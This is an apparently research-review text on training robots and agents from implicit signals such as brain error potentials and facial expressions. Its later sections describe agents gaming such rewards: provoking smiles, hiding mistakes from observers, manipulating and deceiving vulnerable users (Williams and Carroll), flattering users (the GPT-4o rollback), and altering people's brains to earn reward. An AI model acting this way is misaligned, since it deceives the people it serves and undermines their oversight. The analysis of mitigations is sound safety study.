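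A sudden loss of control is also an unusually clear error. *Feel Your Reach* summarises an earlier study by the same group in which people steered a cursor with a joystick. In one condition the cursor jittered, which made losses of control harder to notice, and the brain responses came later and were weaker. Gradual mistakes would probably also produce later and weaker responses, and the program would also need a rule for how much of the movement to punish.

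Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe one preliminary experiment in which a robot did learn from continuous detection. Iturrate's group had a person watch a mobile robot drive around a small arena towards a target that only the person knew. The decoder used overlapping windows and a high threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases missed errors. When the decoder signalled an error, the robot stopped for a second, lowered its estimate for any target ahead of it or in the direction it was turning, and chose a new target. The robot reached the person's target in 60 seconds in the first run and 121 seconds in the second, during which it recovered from false alarms. Only one person took part, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues found no follow-up study.

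## Fitting the decoder to the individual

The time window and threshold that suit one person's brain responses may not suit another's. Most ErrP systems therefore begin with calibration, in which the new user supplies labelled reactions. Researchers have looked for ways to shorten or skip this step.

### Why a decoder fails on someone else

A linear decoder assigns weights to the voltage at fixed times after an action, so it can miss a clear ErrP that comes a little late. Suppose a decoder reports an error when the voltage at 320 milliseconds is well above the voltage at 250 milliseconds, because its first user had a positive peak at 320 and a negative one at 250. If another person's response has the same shape but comes 70 milliseconds later, the negative peak falls at 320 milliseconds, and the decoder classifies the error as a correct action.

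Signal strength at each electrode also depends on where the source lies in the brain and which way the cortex faces there. Both vary between people, and small differences in how the cap sits also change the strength at each electrode.

The equipment matters too. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024), in *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, recorded brain signals from seven people with both dry and gel electrodes, usually on the same day. The dry recordings contained almost three times as much noise, and some peaks differed in size and timing. Some of these differences may have come from changes in the people between sessions, because the two types of electrode were used in separate sessions.

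### What calibration costs

In their 2015 reaching experiments, Iturrate and colleagues calibrated the decoder in runs of 100 actions, 20% of them deliberate errors. After each run, they trained the decoder on all the data collected so far. They stopped when its accuracy passed 80%, or after four runs. They then did one more run in which the decoder's output served as the device's reward, as it would in real use. If accuracy fell below chance in this run, they retrained the decoder and did more runs until it rose above chance.

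Calibration took 25 minutes on average and 45 at most, and each volunteer repeated it for each of the three experiments. A session yielded about 70 examples of errors, or one about every 21 seconds. The volunteers then taught the device in runs that took, excluding rests, about 8 minutes for the cursor and 22 for the simulated arm, so calibration took at least as long as the teaching.

Other ErrP experiments usually need 20 to 30 minutes of calibration, according to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues. If a user had to calibrate for 25 minutes every day, it would take 152 hours a year. A household of four would spend 100 minutes a day on calibration before the robot started learning.

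Collecting enough examples takes longer with slow devices. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* explains that a typewriter controlled by brain signals gives its user only about four results to evaluate per minute. At that rate, collecting 350 examples would take almost an hour and a half. The researchers therefore built a similar-looking but much faster version that people operated with a key. This approach works only if people respond to mistakes in much the same way in both versions.

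### Reusing recordings from another task

Someone who has calibrated a decoder for a cursor might be able to use it for a robot arm. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a study in which Iturrate's group compared ErrPs from six people who watched a cursor, a simulated arm and a real arm. The peaks came at different times in the three tasks, but their size and overall shape did not differ significantly.

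In 2013 the group found that a decoder became significantly less accurate when they moved it from one task to another. They had already tried one remedy, correcting for the difference in timing. If the main peak comes at 300 milliseconds with the cursor and 360 with the arm, for example, a program can shift the cursor recordings by 60 milliseconds and train the arm's decoder on them. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that the group reached about 81% accuracy with such a correction in 2012, and that in its 2014 study uncorrected transfer was always worse than training a decoder on the new task. The correction shortens calibration but may not remove it, because the program still has to estimate the new delay.

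Decoders can also use features that depend less on exact timing. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a six-person test in which decoders lost less accuracy between tasks when they used the strength of slow brain rhythms instead of the voltage at each moment.

A decoder trained on a person's responses recorded while they observe a robot can also work when that person interacts with it. Kim and Kirchner tested this with eight people in 2016 and found a balanced accuracy of 79%. For four of the eight, this decoder did worse than one trained on their own interaction errors. A decoder trained on other people's interaction errors scored 75%, so in this experiment changing the person lowered accuracy slightly more than changing the type of error.

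### Reusing other people's recordings

Researchers can test whether a decoder works for a new user by training it on all participants but one, testing it on that person, and repeating this for each participant. Iturrate's group did this with four people in 2011, Schönleitner and colleagues with 12 in 2019, and Lopes-Dias and colleagues with the 15 people who had suddenly lost control of a robot arm. The table compares these pooled decoders with personal ones, using figures reported by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues. The values are balanced accuracies, except for Iturrate's, which are plain accuracies.

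| Study | Personal decoder | Pooled decoder | Decoder from simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate, 2011 | 76% | 70% | – |
| Schönleitner, 2019 | 88.3% | 72.7% | – |
| Lopes-Dias | 78.4% | 80.3% | – |
| Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, gel electrodes | 82.3% | 72.6% | 71.0% |
| Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, dry electrodes | 78.8% | 71.2% | 62.7% |

The pooled decoder usually scores 6 to 16 points lower than a personal one. In Lopes-Dias's experiment it did as well overall, helping people whose personal decoders were worse than average but doing worse for some of those above average. A pooled decoder isn't tailored to any one person, but it learns from many more errors than one person can supply in a session, so it is most useful to people whose own recordings are few or noisy.

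The last column comes from a decoder that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trained only on simulated EEG. They simulated 15 people, each responding to 1,200 actions, of which 20% were errors. After each error, the program generated the four peaks listed earlier for interaction errors. It varied their height, width and timing by 20%, shifted the whole response by up to 100 milliseconds, and added noise from 80 other places in the brain. A support vector machine then learned to separate errors from correct actions.

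On real people, it found errors about as often as the pooled decoder did but raised more false alarms. The researchers think this is because few publications describe the brain's response to a correct action, which made that half of the simulation less realistic. On 13 more people, who tried to steer a game by imagining hand movements, it scored 70.8%, compared with 77.9% for the pooled decoder.

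A short calibration can recover much of the lost accuracy. When Schönleitner's group adapted the pooled decoder with labelled responses from the new user, its balanced accuracy rose from 72.7% to 84.3%. When the decoder's own predictions served as the labels, accuracy fell to 68.5%, because it was training on its own errors. This automatic adaptation helped only people for whom the decoder already worked better than average, so it would widen the gap between users.

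More recent work has not removed the problem. The decoder in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* was typically right 70 to 90% of the time when tested on a person left out of its training data, but for some people it was only slightly better than chance. Ren, Kumar and colleagues (2024) write in *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* that current methods do not generalise well enough across tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write about EEG interfaces in general in *Render EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces Calibration-Free*, and still consider calibration for each user a severe obstacle to practical use.

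### One mapping for every face, or one each

A program that reads facial expressions can adjust to each person without labels. Say one person's smile intensity is 1 at rest and 3 when she is pleased, while another's is 0 at rest and 1 when he is pleased. A program that counts any intensity above 2 as approval will miss his approval. If it first subtracts each person's resting value, it can count any rise of more than 0.5 and detect both. Jaques and colleagues similarly measured each viewer's expressions relative to that person's average face.

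Subtracting a baseline corrects for how much a face moves but not for what the movement means. If one user smiles when a robot succeeds and another smiles in frustration when it fails, the program needs labelled reactions from both. Earlier evidence suggests that such labels help. The neckband detector of Parreira and colleagues became much more accurate with a small amount of the wearer's own data, though its test probably exaggerated the gain. The single mapping that Li and colleagues trained on museum visitors also worked on new people, but in a different task, so the two results do not show how much a personal model adds.

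A single mapping is also likely to work best for people who resemble those it was trained on. Cui and colleagues trained theirs on 17 people, mostly computer science students. Barrett and colleagues found that the link between facial expressions and emotions varies across cultures, so such a mapping could work less well for users from other cultures. Testing this would require measuring accuracy separately for different groups, each with enough people to compare.

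### People whose reactions stay unreadable

Even personal calibration fails for some people. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues recorded seven participants, one of whom had no clear ErrP with either type of electrode. Decoding facial expressions similarly fails when a person's face doesn't move.

Average accuracy can hide the people for whom a decoder barely works. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time for nine people and 52% for three. The average is 73%, but it rises to 80% if the researchers exclude those three. A new user would then expect the decoder to work well, although it barely worked for one in four of the people tested.

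Researchers exclude participants for various reasons, including tiredness and movement, but a household robot would have to work despite both in daily use. In the comparison of electrodes, Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues dropped two of ten participants for technical faults and a third who had slept badly and could not concentrate. In *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play a game and analysed data from 21. They excluded eight because of disturbances in the EEG and one who moved too much.

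Accuracy varies widely even among people whose signals a decoder can read. In Kim and colleagues' gesture experiment with a real robot arm, balanced accuracy ranged from 73 to 98%. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, the robot would need more than four times as many reactions from the person with the lowest accuracy as from the person with the highest.

It is less clear whether some groups systematically benefit less. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a study by Spüler and colleagues that used ErrPs to correct the mistakes of a brain-controlled typewriter. Six people with severe motor disabilities gained 0.37 bits of information per selection, compared with 0.73 for eight able-bodied people of similar age. Disability may not explain the difference, because the groups were small and nine younger able-bodied people gained only 0.44. The participants with amyotrophic lateral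 sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had ErrPs similar to those of healthy people.

Some ErrP components also change with age, and Chavarriaga and colleagues note that the effect on decoding is unknown. Iturrate's volunteers were in their early twenties and able-bodied. A pooled decoder trained on people like them could work poorly for an older user with a disability, who could also find a long calibration session especially tiring.

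### Drift

A decoder that fits its user at first may fit less well later. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, the ErrP's negative peak came earlier as the experiment went on, while its size did not change. The researchers attribute this to habituation rather than fatigue, because an earlier study had found that fatigue changed the peak's size but not its timing. A decoder with a fixed time window would gradually miss the peak as it shifted.

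The size of a person's ErrPs can change as well. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment in which people guided a robot through a large virtual maze. Some became bored in the second half, and their ErrPs shrank. In another experiment, ErrPs were smaller when people had to do difficult mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm. This makes it less likely that people can give feedback through brain signals while busy with something else. A decoder calibrated on someone who is paying full attention may miss many of her responses once she starts another task, such as cooking.

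Changes in electrode position and contact add to the drift between sessions. *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG* states that personal decoders for brain-computer interfaces generally work best with calibration data from the same day, and that shifts in attention and fatigue may be pronounced after a stroke. However, Chavarriaga and colleagues cite two studies in which ErrP decoders worked just as well several months later, though both involved only a few healthy people and a simple cursor task. Daily calibration may be unnecessary for some users, and a short test with a few deliberate mistakes could show when a system needs new data.

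### Calibrating without known mistakes

Such a test, like calibration, requires knowing which actions are mistakes. Xu and colleagues avoided this circularity by calibrating on a different game.

*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to calibrate the decoder on the task itself. The program has a list of possible targets but no information about which one the user wants. For each target, it labels every past move as right or wrong, as if the user wanted that target. It then trains a decoder on those labels and tests how well it predicts the labels of brain signals left out of training. Only the labels based on the correct target should sort the signals into two consistent groups.

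In a simplified example, each brain response is a single number, about 1 after a correct move and 5 after an error. A cursor moves along a row from square 4 to 8 and then back to 7, and the responses to its five moves are 1, 1, 5, 5 and 1. If the target is square 6, the correct moves have the values 1, 1 and 1, and the errors have the values 5 and 5. If the target is square 9, the four moves to the right are correct but have the mixed values 1, 1, 5 and 5. Square 6 therefore explains the responses better, and the program can infer this without prior information about what an error response looks like.

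The method can fail when two targets are symmetrical. If the only candidates are the two ends of the row, every move that is correct for one is wrong for the other, so both targets separate the responses into correct and wrong moves equally well. The researchers broke such ties by using the fact that responses to errors are stronger on average. They also included an action that declares the target reached, which is correct only in the target square.

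Eight people tried the calibration-free system on a 5-by-5 grid for 500 moves each. It took an average of 165 moves to reach the first target, or about nine minutes without rests, and about 60 moves to reach each later one. It reached an average of 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 wrong ones per person. In a simulation with the same brain signals, a conventional system used about 200 moves for calibration and then reached 4.0 correct targets and 0.1 wrong ones. Skipping calibration saved time, but about 18% of the targets the system reached were wrong, compared with about 2% for the conventional system.

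Results still differed between people, with the system reaching 16 correct targets and 2 wrong ones for one person and 2 of each for another. The user also can't change her mind on the way to a target, because the program assumes that all her responses since the last target concern the same goal.

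## Why an agent may learn to provoke favourable reactions

Even a perfect decoder, fitted to a user who never changes, can detect only that the user smiled. A robot rewarded for smiles can earn them by sorting the recycling well or by dropping bottles in an amusing way. If dropping bottles brings more smiles, a robot that learns well will do so.

### The argument and two examples

The argument has four premises:

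1. The agent maximises the decoded reaction.
2. Behaviour other than good work also changes the decoded reaction.
3. Some of that behaviour brings more reward than good work.
4. The agent is able to behave in that way and to discover that it pays.

If all four premises are true, the agent will end up provoking reactions at the expense of its task. The first is true whenever the designer uses the decoded reaction as the reward. The second is hard to deny, since people smile at jokes, at each other and at their own faces in a webcam window. The other two depend on the person, the task and the agent.

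Suppose a robot sorts bottles and cans into bins and gets 1 point for every smile. A correct sort draws a smile 30 percent of the time, while a comic fumble, in which the bottle slips and lands in the wrong bin, draws one 60 percent of the time. The robot fumbles a few times by accident while exploring, and its estimate of the reward for that movement climbs towards 0.6. Because a correct sort earns only about 0.3 on average, the robot starts to repeat the fumble. It can learn this without any concept of humour, and even though the decoder has correctly detected real smiles.

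Better decoding makes the problem worse. If the decoder finds 80 percent of smiles and wrongly reports one in 10 percent of the other cases, the average rewards are

correct sort: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

fumble: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

The fumble's advantage is 0.21 with this decoder and 0.30 with a perfect one.

Small changes to the example can reverse the result. If the person frowned at the other 40 percent of fumbles and each frown lost the robot a point, fumbling would average 0.2 points and the robot would do better to sort. The robot would also do better to sort if it got a point for every correct sort, unless a smile was worth more than about 3.3 points. People also tire of jokes, so the fumble may soon stop being funny. The robot then does best by sorting most of the time and fumbling only when it would be funny again, which its owner could easily mistake for ordinary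 clumsiness.

An agent that loses reward for error-related potentials has a different way to cheat, which is to keep its mistakes from being noticed. Say a kitchen robot loses a point whenever the decoder reports an ErrP, and 20 percent of its actions are mistakes. The decoder detects 70 percent of the mistakes the person sees and raises a false alarm after 10 percent of all other actions. While the person is watching, the robot loses

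0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 points per action.

When the robot is hidden behind an open cupboard door, it loses only the 0.10 that comes from false alarms. It would lose the same amount if it worked in full view without making mistakes, and hiding is probably easier to learn.

An agent may also be rewarded for predictable mistakes. The size of an ErrP seems to depend partly on what the observer expects, so a robot that always puts the cups on the wrong shelf may draw weaker responses as the observer gets used to it. Iturrate's reaching devices earned +1 whenever the decoder found no ErrP, so a device that was allowed to wait could have collected that reward by standing still.

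### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The dispute over this kind of reward began before most of the experiments. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should have human happiness as their basic motive. He did not believe that fixed rules such as Asimov's laws of robotics could control them, because rules are ambiguous and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted simple machines to learn first to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as a permanent source of reward and punishment.

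Hibbard saw that this reward could also have loopholes. A machine that maximised average happiness might earn more reward if unhappy people died, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also suggested rewarding predicted future happiness and measures such as health and wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had raised his objection by May 2003. Hibbard quotes him in a mailing-list message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), as arguing that either a euphoric drug or an enormous number of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine with these values. Yudkowsky added that the machine would seem to work properly as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins. If he was right, testing a weak machine would not reveal the problem.

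Yudkowsky (2007) returned to the proposal in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks whether a neural network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, and a superintelligence had this network built in, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard quoted this passage, the chapter's best known, when he answered a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006).

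Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. In another message from that June, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human. He also objected that Yudkowsky had linked his idea to an unrelated failed neural-network experiment.

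Hibbard's first point partly answers the smiley-face example, but it is weaker than it seems because the machine's intelligence is separate from the recogniser that issues its reward. A machine could know that a mannequin isn't a person and still make mannequins if the recogniser counted them as people. Hibbard would have to show that the recogniser improves along with the rest of the machine. The drug example is harder to answer because it involves no recognition error. A drugged person is a real person with a real smile, so even a perfect recogniser would give the machine full reward.

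Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an outdated version of his idea. In 2004, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One set of learning processes would recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. Another set would learn how to act, with the recognised happiness as reward. People's feedback could correct the recogniser if it began to count mannequins as people, as long as it had not already included the mannequins among those whose agreement it needed. But the machine can also influence whether people agree, since people under a euphoric drug might well agree that they were happy.

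In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepts the main objection to his 2001 proposal, that it might lead machines to alter people to make them express more happiness. He connects this with Marcus Hutter's 2005 warning that an advanced AI might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it. An illustration in the book shows an agent that first earns its reward by helping a person, then operates on his brain so that he rewards it whether or not it helps.

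People still disagree about the smiley-face example. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Hibbard in one respect, finding it hard to call a machine intelligent if it reduces happiness to a count of smileys, but it also treats badly specified values as a real problem in AI. For a household robot, the drug is the more useful part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the robot is unlikely to build mannequins but could well find something that makes people smile more than its work does.

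### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give such failures a common mathematical form. They add two things to the standard model of reinforcement learning, a true reward that the agent never observes and a corruption function C. In state s the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where Ṙ(s) is the true reward. Where nothing is wrong, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. In the shower C therefore turns every true reward into 1, and a robot that maximises observed reward will stay there.

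Averaging more readings doesn't correct this error, because it depends on the situation. In the sorting example, the person smiles at fumbles because she finds them funny, so her smiles make a fumble seem more valuable than it is, however accurately the camera reads them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can solve this problem in general. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent with full information. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

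Suppose the sorting robot could be in either of two households. In the first, the owner wants bottles in the right bins, so the true reward is 1 for a correct sort and 0 for a fumble. In the second, the owner finds recycling pointless and wants only to be entertained, so the rewards are reversed. Both owners smile at 30 percent of correct sorts and 60 percent of fumbles, so the robot can't tell the households apart, however many smiles it collects. If it handles 100 bottles and sorts a share f of them correctly, it earns a true reward of 100f in the first household and 100(1 − f) in the second. These add up to 100, so in at least one household the robot gets no more than 50, when an ideal robot would get 100.

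To do better, a designer has to assume something about how the observed reward relates to the true one. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain situations safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They do not assume that the two rewards are always close, because all their examples violate this. Even under their assumptions, an agent that weighs all the remaining possibilities by their probability can have close to the maximum regret. For a robot that learns from faces, a safe situation might be a supervised session in which the person's pay depends on the work, as in Cui and colleagues' taxi task. Nobody has counted the corrupt situations in a household, where a pet or a song on the radio can make somebody smile.

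### The evidence so far

The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often real agents go wrong. An experiment with the computer game Tetris comes closer to real behaviour. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether an agent could get more feedback from people by playing badly. Students trained TAMER agents by pressing keys. One group had an agent that always made the move with the highest predicted feedback. In a second group, the agent made worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The program measured frequency by updating two numbers after each move,

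a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer responded, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1,

and dividing a by b. For a trainer who always responds, the ratio is 1. A single missed response lowers it to 0.2, and a response to the next move brings it back to 0.84. Trainers who stopped responding therefore soon saw worse play, and could make it stop by pressing a key. A third group had agents that played badly just as often, but followed the feedback history of a trainer in the second group instead of their own trainer's. This separated the effect of bad play from that of bad play in response to silence.

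The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play well, since a drop in quality is hard to see in an agent that always plays badly. Among these, the 10 people whose agents reacted to silence gave feedback more often than the 16 whose agents always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Across all trainers, the agents that misbehaved learned to play significantly worse. Li and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that an agent can elicit more feedback, though its own performance suffers. The experiment supports the drop in performance well but gives much weaker evidence of extra feedback.

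The experiment also tests only part of the argument, because its designers programmed the agent to play badly, so it did not learn for itself that bad play brought more feedback. The measure of frequency counted punishments and rewards equally, so more feedback did not necessarily mean more approval. At most, the experiment is weak evidence that an agent can change people's feedback by means other than performing well. Influencing feedback in this way isn't always harmful. In 2013 Li, Hung and colleagues designed displays to keep trainers involved, so that they would give more and better feedback. According to Li's later paper on the museum visitors, telling trainers how they compared with others led to more feedback and to agents that performed better.

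Language models provide stronger evidence that an agent can find such behaviour by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others properly.

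A hypothetical example shows how an agent can gain by manipulating only some users. Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative answer raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. If the agent manipulates everyone, the average rating changes by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, and training would eliminate the behaviour. If it manipulates only the vulnerable users, the average rises by 0.01. This gain is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty to offset it, and a test on randomly chosen users would usually miss the behaviour. A household robot can tell people apart even more easily, because it sees the same few faces every day.

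OpenAI had a less extreme problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, though it also included other changes.

Both cases involve explicit feedback, and Williams and Carroll's users were simulated. Both resemble learning from smiles in that the program earns reward for a person's response and can influence that response. But a language model can produce any text, whereas most of the agents trained on faces or brain signals had only a few permitted actions, which weakens the analogy. Iturrate's cursor and robot arms, for instance, could not tell jokes, hide, or wait for the observer to look away.

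No agent in the implicit-signal experiments described above is reported to have learned to provoke reactions at the expense of its task. This is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any of those agents could have done so. Two results come close. The tutoring robot Tega, whose reward did not depend on how much Spanish the children learned, could make them look happier but less engaged by yawning. McDuff and Kapoor's simulated cars could keep the driver's predicted reaction calm by hardly moving.

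### Do involuntary signals prevent this?

People can fake a smile or deliberately press the wrong button, but they can hardly produce an error-related potential (ErrP) or a change in skin conductance at will. Using these signals as reward therefore makes it harder for people to deceive the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from provoking real reactions, as the sorting robot did when it made its owner smile.

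Relying on involuntary signals also makes it harder for people to correct an agent that exploits those signals. Someone who rewards a robot by pressing a button can stop when she notices that it is performing for her approval. She may still laugh at its next fumble, however, and an electrode cap would record her brain's response to a mistake even if she had decided to ignore it.

### Reactions as evidence about a fixed reward

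An agent that treats reactions as evidence about what its owner wants gains nothing by provoking a smile if its model of her is right. Suppose a sorting robot is unsure whether its owner wants correct sorting or entertainment. If its model correctly predicts that she would smile at 60 percent of fumbles in either case, a smile after a fumble doesn't change the probability of either hypothesis. Any other evidence that she wants correct sorting still counts, so the robot has no reason to fumble.

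This protection disappears if the reaction mapping ignores context. Suppose that, under the mapping, people smile at 50 percent of good events and 25 percent of bad ones, whatever the event. The robot starts with even odds, then sorts ten bottles correctly and fumbles ten. It sees three smiles after the correct sorts and six after the fumbles. The table shows how much each observation multiplies the odds that the owner wants fumbles.

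| Observation | Factor | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Smile after a fumble | 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 | 6 |
| No smile after a fumble | 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3 | 4 |
| Smile after a correct sort | 0.25 / 0.50 = 1/2 | 3 |
| No smile after a correct sort | 0.75 / 0.50 = 3/2 | 7 |

Multiplying all the factors gives

2⁶ × (2/3)⁴ × (1/2)³ × (3/2)⁷ = 27,

so the robot is now 96 percent certain that its owner wants it to fumble. After another twenty bottles with the same results, the odds are 729 to 1. This robot isn't trying to collect smiles. It has drawn the wrong conclusion about its task, and the bottles end up in the wrong bins just the same.

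Cui and colleagues' mapping ignores context so that it can work across tasks. If it used context, the designer would have to record how people react to fumbles, near misses and successes in each new task. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that infers rewards from a person's behaviour can make a similar error. In their example, the agent systematically misreads something the person does in a certain situation as a wish to stay there, so it overestimates how desirable the situation is.

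### Freezing the mapping

If a decoder keeps recalibrating itself, the agent can also influence which faces the decoder learns to count as approving. This could happen, for example, if the decoder treats whatever the person does after a completed task as approval. Freezing the decoder after training prevents this, but a frozen decoder, such as the hard-wired recogniser in Hibbard's 2001 design, still rewards every smile the agent provokes. It also can't adapt if a person's reactions change over time. Hibbard gave a similar reason for his 2004 revision, arguing that a recogniser that keeps learning would be safer in a world that machines are changing.

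Designers can go further and predict the reaction with a model that stays fixed while the agent learns, as McDuff and Kapoor did with the driver's pulse. Their car had nobody to influence during learning, but it could still exploit the predictor. There was also no driver present to become impatient if the car stood still.

### Rewarding only immediate effects

An agent that counts future reactions can learn provocations that take preparation. Suppose the sorting robot can hide its owner's glove, which draws no smile, and pull it out of the recycling at the next step, which draws a smile 90 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trick is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while two correct sorts are worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. A robot that counts only the immediate reaction never begins the trick, because hiding the glove is worth 0 and sorting is worth 0.3.

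TAMER chooses actions based only on the immediate feedback it expects, so it would not learn to play badly now to get more feedback later, which is what Knox's misbehaving agents were programmed to do. But it would still learn to fumble, because the smile comes right after the fumble.

A short horizon makes it harder for an agent to learn to plan ahead. Knox and colleagues justify TAMER's short horizon by arguing that human trainers consider an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the agent doesn't have to. This is reasonable for someone who watches a game and decides which key to press. It is less convincing for a smile or an ErrP, which may reflect only what has just happened. With a short horizon, a robot that clears a path before carrying a heavy pot gets no credit for clearing the path unless the observer understands the purpose and reacts to it.

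### Removing the gain from influencing people

A more selective method keeps the long horizon but excludes reward that comes from changing the person. A fumble affects smiles along two causal paths, by putting the bottle in the wrong bin and by putting the owner in a silly mood. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects along paths the designer approves. Here, the program would estimate how likely the owner would be to smile at the result if the antics had not changed her mood. If she would then smile 30 percent of the time at a bottle in the right bin and 5 percent of the time at one in the wrong bin, sorting scores 0.30 and fumbling scores 0.05.

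This requires a causal model that can separate the two effects, but a camera records only one smile. If the model attributes the laughter to the position of the bottle, the robot is again rewarded for fumbling. When the reward is a reaction, every causal path to it runs through the person, so the designer can't simply exclude her from the calculation and has to decide which of her responses count as judgement. The method also protects her less than it may seem to, because the robot no longer benefits from changing her mood but isn't penalised for upsetting her by accident.

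Hibbard's 2014 solution removes the gain by fixing the judges in time. The agent rates each possible future by the values people hold now:

U(future) = average over all people of uₙₒᵥᵥ(future),

where uₙₒᵥᵥ is the rating, from 0 to 1, that a person as she is today would give that future. Say that one plan really helps people, and that both their present and their future selves would rate the result 0.8. Another plan alters their brains so that they are delighted with everything. The altered people would rate the result 1, but today's people would rate it 0.1. An agent that seeks the approval of future people chooses the surgery, while Hibbard's agent chooses to help.

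To obtain these ratings, one program would only observe people and build a model of them. A second program, which acts, would show simulated futures to the simulated people and ask them for ratings. The list of people is also fixed, so the agent can't raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please.

Such a model requires far more than a smile detector can supply, and the agent would depend on the model's accuracy. Fixed values also become outdated. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines kept serving values that people had abandoned, so he wants the agent to relearn people's values periodically. But each update would include any changes the agent had caused since the last one, even if it had not aimed for them.

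### Less optimisation and more checking

Everitt and colleagues also examine *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 behaviours. Of the 100 that draw the most smiles, 95 are useful work and 5 are clowning, and the clowning draws the most. An agent that maximises smiles would always clown, while one that picks at random from the top 100 would clown 5 percent of the time, though it would also usually miss the best useful behaviour. Quantilisation works only if good behaviours far outnumber corrupt ones, so it would help little with a robot that can only sort or fumble.

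The most direct protection is to ask people what they think of the result. Suppose the sorting robot's owner checks one bottle in twenty and deducts K points if it is in the wrong bin. A fumble is then worth 0.6 − 0.05K on average, compared with 0.3 for a correct sort, so sorting correctly earns more once K exceeds 6. If she checked one bottle in a hundred, K would have to exceed 30. This holds only if the robot can't predict which bottles she will check. Williams and Carroll's models learned to identify users they could manipulate, and a robot might learn to sort properly only on the days when she looks into the bins.

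Her judgement depends on what she sees. She may reward the joke if she watches the fumble and then presses a button, but she judges only the sorting if she looks into the bins in the evening. Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion. Of the learning methods they compare, they consider two safest because of how their feedback loops are built: learning values from stories, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets trustworthy evaluations of only some situations. Both give the agent information about a situation from outside the channel that the situation may have corrupted.

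Explicit checks require effort that implicit feedback was meant to save, although checking one bottle in twenty is much less work than checking them all. They also cover only what the owner can see afterwards. The owner can tell from a full bin where the bottles went, but not whether the robot frightened the cat on the way.

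## When people know their reactions are being used

An owner who learns that her robot adjusts its behavior to her facial expressions may start smiling to encourage it, or exaggerate her frowns so that it can't miss them. She may also keep a straight face because she doesn't want a machine to study her. Expressions she puts on for the robot are explicit feedback. A designer who wants unintended reactions therefore has a reason not to tell her, but then she can't consent to having her reactions used.

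### What Cui and colleagues told their participants

Cui and colleagues got participants' consent before recording them, did not tell them how the recordings would be used, and debriefed them at the end of the session. The taxi and the arm did not respond to faces in these sessions, so nobody was unknowingly training an agent while they watched.

This works for an experiment that lasts an hour or two. A household robot that learns for years has no final session. If its owner found out after a month, she couldn't go back to reacting as if she didn't know. The manufacturer has to tell her at the start, so it matters how much knowing changes her reactions.

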